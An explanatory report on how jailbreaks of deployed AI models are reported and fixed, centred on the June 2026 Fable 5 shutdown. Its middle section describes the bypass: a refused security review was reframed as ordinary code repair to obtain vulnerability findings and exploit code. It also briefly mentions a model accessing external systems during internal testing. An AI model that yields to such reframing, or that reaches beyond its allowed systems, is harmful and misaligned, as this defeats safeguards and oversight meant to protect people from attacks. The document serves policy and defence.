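# Who must fix a reported jailbreak in a deployed AI model, and how fast

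## What jailbreaks and safeguards are, and who handles a report

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards to obtain output they are meant to block. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or closing the accounts of people who keep making them. Developers worry most about jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because people could use that help to do a great deal of damage.

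No developer has managed to rule out jailbreaks. Davies (2025) said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had broken every model it had tried in two years of attacks. Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full robustness is "probably impossible". A company that runs a model therefore needs a way to learn about jailbreaks and deal with them while the model is in use. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning of a reported jailbreak, and the company took the model offline for almost three weeks.

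### The layers of safeguards

Most people use hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Every request and answer passes through those computers, so the company can put checks around the model as well as train the model itself. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth", a security term for using several layers of protection because each one has holes. An attacker then has to get through several layers.

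Refusal training is the innermost layer. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This works against people who simply ask, but less well against someone who disguises the request or builds up to it over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, includes a test of such attacks, using strategies that adapt from turn to turn. OpenAI ran it without the full set of production safeguards, so the score reflects this layer rather than the finished product. Davies found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the large gains to targeted investment, including in classifiers.

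Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. OpenAI also uses classifiers that track the model's internal activity and can stop an answer halfway. A classifier can catch a request that the model would have answered, but it can also miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so fewer harmful requests get through but more programmers have ordinary work refused.

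A classifier can't always tell from text alone whether a request is legitimate. Breaking into a network is a crime or a paid security test depending on who authorised it, and Anthropic says this context separates legitimate high-risk security work from harmful work. Access limits address this by vetting the user. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request. Vetting offers little protection if a trusted user is dishonest or has their account stolen.

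Monitoring works largely after the fact. Automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as a dangerous task split into innocent-looking pieces. They cannot take back an answer the user already has, but they can give the company grounds to ban the account. The technique still works for everyone else who knows it, and the banned user may come back under another name.

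Companies spread this protection unevenly. Davies reported that on one model, his team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He called time to a successful attack a rough measure, but the gap helps explain how a model can look robust in its developer's safety report and still produce offensive output on social media the same day. Most of the layers don't protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run a copy without the classifiers or monitoring and can also alter the weights to remove the refusals.

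### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Imagine a library chatbot that must never reveal the ending of a novel. As a safety margin, its developer has also set a classifier to block questions about the last chapter's title. A reader who coaxes out the title has found what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, which gets past the classifier but exposes only material within the safety margin. A phrasing that reveals the ending of one detective story but fails on every other book is a narrow jailbreak. A phrasing that works for any novel in the library is a universal jailbreak.

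The word "universal" has more than one meaning. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if one technique unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Davies adds that it should work throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, not just produce a single toxic remark. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that affect many AI systems at once. So a jailbreak can be universal in Anthropic's sense and still work on only one company's model.

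People also use the word "jailbreak" for some tricks that Anthropic does not consider cybersecurity risks, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

### The parties

The developer trains the model and controls its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A deployer, which can be the same company, offers the model to users through its own product or cloud, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Fable 5.

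People who find jailbreaks have very different relationships with the developer. Contracted testers work by agreement, often before release, and the non-profit FAR.AI does this for many developers. Bounty hunters join a programme that rewards qualifying finds, usually under secrecy terms set by the developer. Unsolicited researchers have no agreement with the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that these researchers may break the developer's usage policy just by probing for harmful output. Both authors have a stake in the matter, as Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

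Government testers include UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Regulators enforce legal duties, such as the incident reporting that the EU's AI Act requires. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test may never lead to an incident, so a duty to report incidents does not necessarily cover it.

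### The path of a report

1. Find. Someone obtains blocked output and checks whether the technique works again, and on what else.
2. Report. The finder sends the technique and the evidence to the developer or to a go-between. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version and the route by which the finder reached it, since one model may sit behind a website, a programming interface and another company's product.
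3. Grade. The developer reproduces the jailbreak and judges how serious it is, including how much it adds to what an attacker could do with other tools.
4. Mitigate. The developer reduces the possible harm, perhaps by blocking a whole topic for the time being, even though the weakness remains.
5. Fix. The developer changes the safeguards, for example by retraining a classifier, until the technique and ideally its variants rarely work.
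6. Retest. The developer, the finder or a government tester attacks the new safeguards. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that someone should check whether the fix has caused new problems.
7. Disclose. The parties tell other affected companies and, when it is safe, the public.
8. Withdraw, if need be. The developer takes the model away from some or all users.

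The steps in handling a report don't always happen in the same order. A developer may have to restrict a model before anyone has agreed on a severity grade, and a developer that knows a rival's model is also vulnerable may share the finding long before its own fix is ready.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Most of this path comes from software security, where researchers and companies argued for years over who may publish a flaw and when. Publishing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers, but keeping it secret leaves users unable to protect themselves, and someone else may find it anyway. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988, and its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, describes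 the aim as reducing the attacker's advantage while the flaw is being fixed.

The finder tells the vendor, the company that makes or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against other work and prepares a patch. If the parties fall out, or the flaw touches many products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. After publication the customers install the patch. (CERT/CC calls whoever must do this the "deployer", a different sense from the AI one.)

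The embargo is the period of silence before publication. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners advise vendors to set time frames in advance and adjust them with the researcher. They warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, and that one with many participants is more likely to leak. They also tell vendors to look for other flaws of the same class and to let the researcher validate the fix.

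### Where jailbreaks differ from software bugs

An ordinary bug might crash a program when someone types a name longer than 200 characters, because a programmer forgot to check the length. An engineer finds the line, adds the check and tries a long name again. The new version has a number, so anyone can see whether they are running it.

Developers can seldom fix a jailbreak by correcting a line of code. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, explained in earlier work on machine learning that models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their flaws are often harder to pin down than those in ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. The developer can retrain the model or put a better classifier in front of it, but neither removes a known fault. Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks may exploit a fundamental capability of the model and take a long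 time to patch.

Jailbreaks also work only some of the time, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a new classifier blocks a technique in 99 of every 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. These figures overstate the danger if monitoring would notice the repeated attempts, or if the rare success yields nothing useful. Anthropic makes the second point about its June 2026 fix, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

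A jailbreak is a piece of language, so a finder can paraphrase it, translate it or combine it with another trick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all from combinations of simple public techniques. Blocking one exact prompt does little when so many others work. Sources disagree about how much harder it is to block a whole family of related prompts. Google has said that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block an entire class from a few examples.

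Finally, the same technique may work on several companies' models. Software has a similar problem because many products share components, and CERT/CC has long coordinated among vendors. But reports about AI models often go to a single company. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute says that a person who spots a problem in one model is not checking all the others for it.

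*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, describes whether AI needs its own disclosure rules as an open question. Only 18% of the vendors explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. Hosted models are easier to fix than software in one respect, because the developer can change a classifier for all users at once without waiting for them to install anything.

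The parties may disagree about what counts as a fix. The developer may consider a jailbreak fixed once the reported prompt stops working, while the finder may want paraphrases blocked too. A government may care only whether anyone can still get the dangerous output by any method. A classifier strict enough to satisfy all three could make the model useless for legitimate security work. The parties may also disagree about whether anything needed fixing, since a jailbreak into the safety margin produces output that the developer considers harmless.

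"On time" is also ambiguous. The clock could start when the report arrives or when the developer has reproduced the jailbreak, and it could stop at the first emergency block or only after the developer has retested the variants. A company can meet one of these deadlines in a day and miss another by months. When several vendors share the weakness, the first to fix it cannot safely publish the details while the same prompt still works on another vendor's model.

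## The Fable 5 shutdown of June 2026, from report to restoration

US officials and Anthropic were arguing about access to the company's models before anyone reported a jailbreak in Fable 5. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It instead offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Glasswing began with 12 partners and grew by about 40 US companies. Anthropic then gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 others.

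According to the Washington Post, officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a case of this kind. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the administration was already discussing these controls when it received Amazon's report.

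### Release and discovery, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It described Fable 5 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, so its case for releasing Fable 5 rested on the new safeguards. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

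Anthropic and the administration disagree about how far the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. An administration official complained to Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. According to multiple sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

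Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, though the date of that first contact is not public. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

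On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent the same day, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including other companies'.

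At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business went further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had all found a workaround in Fable 5. Six independent discoveries would be much stronger evidence of a weakness than a single discovery, even with five other companies raising concerns. Anthropic believed the government had received one potential jailbreak.

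### The directive and the shutdown, 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said that on a 1 pm Eastern call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Politico.

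The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Bloomberg News saw a copy and described it in a report published by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Mythos or Fable to anyone in another country or to any foreign national anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He later told Reuters he feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Security Point Break (2026).

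The order allowed Americans to keep using both models but barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

The shutdown also affected people the government presumably did not want to cut off. Some NSA analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Defense One (2026), although the agency might have been able to keep using earlier versions. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5.

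### What Amazon had found

After Fable 5 refused to do a security review, the researchers presented the work as ordinary code repair and got the model to identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case, they also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw. Public descriptions of the report come from Anthropic and a few people who have read it.

The most detailed account is by Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion, which she published in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the same material to Mythos and to Claude Opus, a less powerful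 model. Turning Fable 5's repairs into scripts that tested them took several manual steps.

Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders need it to do, and she did not consider this a bypass. Programmers have to be able to ask for a bug fix, find out why it matters and check that it works. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt would only make the model worse for defence.

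Kahn (2026) points out a difficulty for that reading in *Fix this code*. The model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses in someone else's code. Anthropic, in its account of 30 June, described the most sensitive output as code demonstrating how a vulnerability could be exploited, while Moussouris described it as scripts that test patches. They may mean the same thing, since one way to test a patch is to try to trigger the original flaw.

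Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said he had reviewed the research too. According to TechSpot (2026), he found "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction. Although both experts opposed the export controls and Anthropic had chosen to consult Moussouris, their descriptions of what the technique produced agree.

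### The administration's case

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's position on X on Saturday 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account. He said that Fable 5 was Mythos with guardrails, that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon the government should regulate, and that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had then found a way through the guardrails. Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious, and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product online over safety.

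This argument doesn't depend on the particular bugs in Amazon's report. If the safeguards are all that keep a dangerous capability from the public, a jailbreak found within days of release is a reason to doubt them. Officials also reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. In response to the complaint that other companies' models had similar weaknesses, an administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level of capability.

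The administration's argument is weaker on how much the bypass unlocked. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos say it did not, and Lutnick's letter included no technical findings. A narrow jailbreak can expose a gap in a safeguard without giving an attacker everything behind it. The administration would have needed evidence of a broader bypass to show that Fable 5 now offered the public what Mythos offered trusted partners.

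Concern about China may also have motivated the White House. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group this was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Nolan, summarizing Semafor's reporting, wrote that the White House suspected the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, which is a more serious claim. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the jailbreak with the company.

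The jailbreak alone does not explain well why Lutnick's order restricted both models, because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gives nothing to someone who already has the less restricted Mythos 5. Worry about who was using Mythos would help explain why he included Mythos 5.

Some critics suspected that the export controls were motivated by hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the controls were based on "objective national security concerns". Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated.

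### Anthropic's case

Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It called the jailbreak narrow and said that none of the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it gave an attacker help specific to Mythos.

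Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak, but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. Its engineers could assess Amazon's technique, but not whether officials had other evidence or what would satisfy those officials.

Anthropic's larger objection was to the standard used for the recall. It argued that if one narrow finding could force the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything new. Anthropic had warned at launch that Fable 5, like any model, could be jailbroken. It aimed to keep the easy jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones expensive to develop, and use monitoring to catch those that got through. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute,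 with clear rules and a technical basis.

Many security professionals agreed. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Stamos sent Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked them to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks. By the next day about 100 people had signed it, including some from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom. The signatories conceded that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but said they were "not uniquely good". They listed other models that could review code similarly, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, and argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while adversaries were advancing.

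The letter is good evidence of what working defenders thought these models could do. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself because most signatories had not seen the research, as Moussouris, who also signed the letter, said.

### Whether Anthropic refused, and how long it had

Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had then imposed the controls "reluctantly". He presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, not as a first-hand account of the calls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking gave Axios a similar account, saying that Anthropic initially held that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave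 no details in the first call and just asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Fable 5 was still running when Lutnick's letter arrived, so Anthropic had not taken the model down when officials asked. Both sides agree that the company played down the finding. It is unknown whether Anthropic refused to work on a fix, because the evidence on each side comes from unnamed people or from Sacks, who was relaying what others had told him.

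The two accounts could both be partly true. A company that calls a finding minor and asks to see the evidence may think it is discussing the problem, while officials hear a refusal. Even a willing company could hardly have produced a lasting fix that afternoon. Anthropic announced its new classifier on 30 June, 18 days later. Given 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, it could in practice only withdraw it, or perhaps offer a crude temporary block. Neither side's sources mention such an offer.

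The evidence for the 90-minute deadline comes mainly from sources close to Anthropic, who gave the figure to Axios, Fox Business and Nolan. Herrera and Nolan also report it as a deadline set by the Commerce Department. Counted from the 1 pm call, it would have expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Officials instead describe hours of talks that began early on Friday and ended in export controls as a last resort. A short ultimatum could have followed long talks, but that conflicts with the claim by a source familiar with Anthropic that the company had no earlier warning of a national security concern.

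The parties also dispute whether Amodei could be reached. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Lutnick's letter does not resolve these points. The passages journalists quoted from it set out a licence requirement and do not ask for a fix. On 18 June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns, whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause or repair the model before issuing the order, how much time passed in between, and whether the company had received the facts and a chance to act on them. They requested a reply by 26 June.

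On any of these accounts the government moved fast. Little more than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the order.

### Talks and partial approval, 13 to 26 June

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. Sacks had written that the problem should be "easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act next. By Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had stalled with the controls still in place.

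One obstacle was that nobody had publicly defined a sufficient fix. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that no one could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that, failing that, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Engineers had no way to test for that as they could test a classifier against a jailbreak. The House members had asked Lutnick what the specific criteria were for lifting the licence requirement and who would decide.

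On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would restore both models and include a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger.

The government made its first concession on Friday 26 June, for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could use it again. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which added that it was unclear how Anthropic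 had addressed the government's concerns.

The letter did not mention Fable 5, so that model stayed offline with a jailbreak to fix while the one with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if vetting the users reassured officials, since a few approved institutions are easier to monitor than the general public. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

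### The new classifier and the return of Fable 5

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he cited three commitments by Anthropic as the reason in a letter seen by Reuters. The company would look for security risks and deal with them proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

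Anthropic published its own account the same day. The company had repeated the work in Amazon's report with less capable models, and it reported that several of them found the same flaws, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5 on the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

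If the results are right, they refute the claim that Amazon's output gave attackers something new, but they do not show how far the same technique could go. The researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted, and a task that a small model can do does not show what a stronger model would do on a harder target. Anthropic did not describe a more demanding test, in which the technique is applied to work that only a Mythos-class model can do. It also ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, though others with access to the report and the models could repeat it.

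Anthropic considered the finding minor but, working closely with the government, trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so users can still get this kind of work done without Fable 5.

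Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic's figure is evidence that it could be fixed, at least for the reported technique. But the company says the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which gives some support to the prediction that a fix would weaken the model for defence.

The Commerce Department's CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic published no test figures from CAISI. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order. Good safeguards can still have a gap, so officials may have been right to worry about one, but the testers' view makes it harder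 to believe that the bypass opened the whole of Mythos.

How much the classifier contributed to Lutnick's decision is not public. He listed commitments about future conduct, while Anthropic emphasized the technical work more. On 3 August, five senators complained in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the two sides had negotiated the outcome "outside of public view" and asked how the administration would in future distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

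Fable 5 went back online worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products, and was to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 was available again to the US organisations approved on 26 June, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

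## Who is responsible for the fix: developers, hosts, testers and governments

Usually only the developer can fix a jailbreak, because only the developer can retrain the model and its classifiers. It is less clear whether the developer must fix it. No published agreement between a developer and a government testing body requires the developer to fix what the testers find. The law applies mostly indirectly, through general duties to manage risk and through lawsuits after someone is harmed.

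### What developers have promised

The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Read narrowly, this commitment is met once OpenAI launches the model with adequate safeguards. It could also be read as continuing after launch, because a jailbreak that unlocks the dangerous capability means the risks are no longer sufficiently minimized. Under that broader reading, someone would have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to break the commitment.

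OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly supports the generous reading. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment, and that it draws on post-release monitoring. The word "may" leaves the choice to OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

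Anthropic (2026) calls its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a "voluntary framework". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review of those reports. A published risk report can embarrass a company that has left a serious weakness open, but it does not oblige the company to repair that weakness.

In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it had developed "a range of rapid response options" for jailbreaks. On 30 June 2026, it added that for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Most reports will be far less severe, and for those Anthropic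 promised a response calibrated to severity but set no deadline for a fix.

Customers get less protection from the standard terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply their consumer products "as is", which means they do not guarantee how well the products will work.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that wrote a repair deadline into its framework could face a penalty for missing it. That risk may also discourage companies from including a deadline. The law separately requires developers to report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting and include monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during a model's development, but those measures would not help with a jailbreak in a model already deployed.

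The EU's AI Act comes closer to a duty to repair. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must assess and mitigate that risk, including risk from the model's use. A developer that ignored a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could hardly claim to be doing this. A narrow jailbreak that gets a model to do routine bug-finding might not count as a systemic risk.

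### Cloud hosts and other deployers

A company that builds on someone else's hosted model can't retrain it, but can put its own checks around it. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, makes this point about classifiers and user monitoring. A bank whose chatbot runs on Fable 5 could block every request unrelated to banking, and would then be fairly safe from cyber jailbreaks without waiting for Anthropic. A cloud company that sells the same model to programmers can't restrict requests this tightly, because its customers want the model to work on code.

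Cloud hosts may also hold information that the developer needs. Amazon offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service, and in its 2025 documentation it told customers that those companies could not see their prompts or the answers. Under an arrangement like that, Amazon has to spot the abuse and the developer has to repair the safeguard. Microsoft at that time let approved customers loosen or turn off the content filters on the OpenAI models it hosted. A fix that only improves a filter has no effect for customers who have turned that filter off.

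Contracts between developers and the big cloud companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon had a right to demand a fix for Fable 5. A host can still stop offering the model, though that is a cruder option.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to fix that model later. It can release a corrected version, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers, and an attacker has no reason to upgrade.

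Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights before release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to attempt this: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or trying to remove the knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. Filtering also removes useful knowledge, because the same biology serves vaccine research and weapons, and a model may still piece a dangerous method together from harmless facts. Unlearning may be easy to undo, since a little further training can restore the knowledge. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The Forum says developers rely more on measures applied after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. An open-weight developer can't impose those measures on anyone who runs a private copy.

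The developer still has some duties. It can warn the companies that host its model, and they can put classifiers in front of their own copies. It can also test the next version against the reported technique. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from several duties, but not if their model poses a systemic risk.

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported a UK AISI finding that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a perfect fix to a closed model keeps a given capability away from attackers for perhaps half a year, until someone publishes an open model that has it. That delay is useful because defenders can patch their systems in the meantime, but it is all a government would gain by demanding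 flawless safeguards on closed models while leaving open ones alone.

Governments can test open models too. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But neither CAISI nor Z.ai could fix any flaws in the copies people had already downloaded.

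### What testers can demand

Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers extensive access to their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave testers unprotected versions of its models, internal documents on how its defences worked, and the live scores its classifiers assigned to each jailbreak attempt. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. This access makes flaws much easier to find, but it gives the testers no say over how the companies respond.

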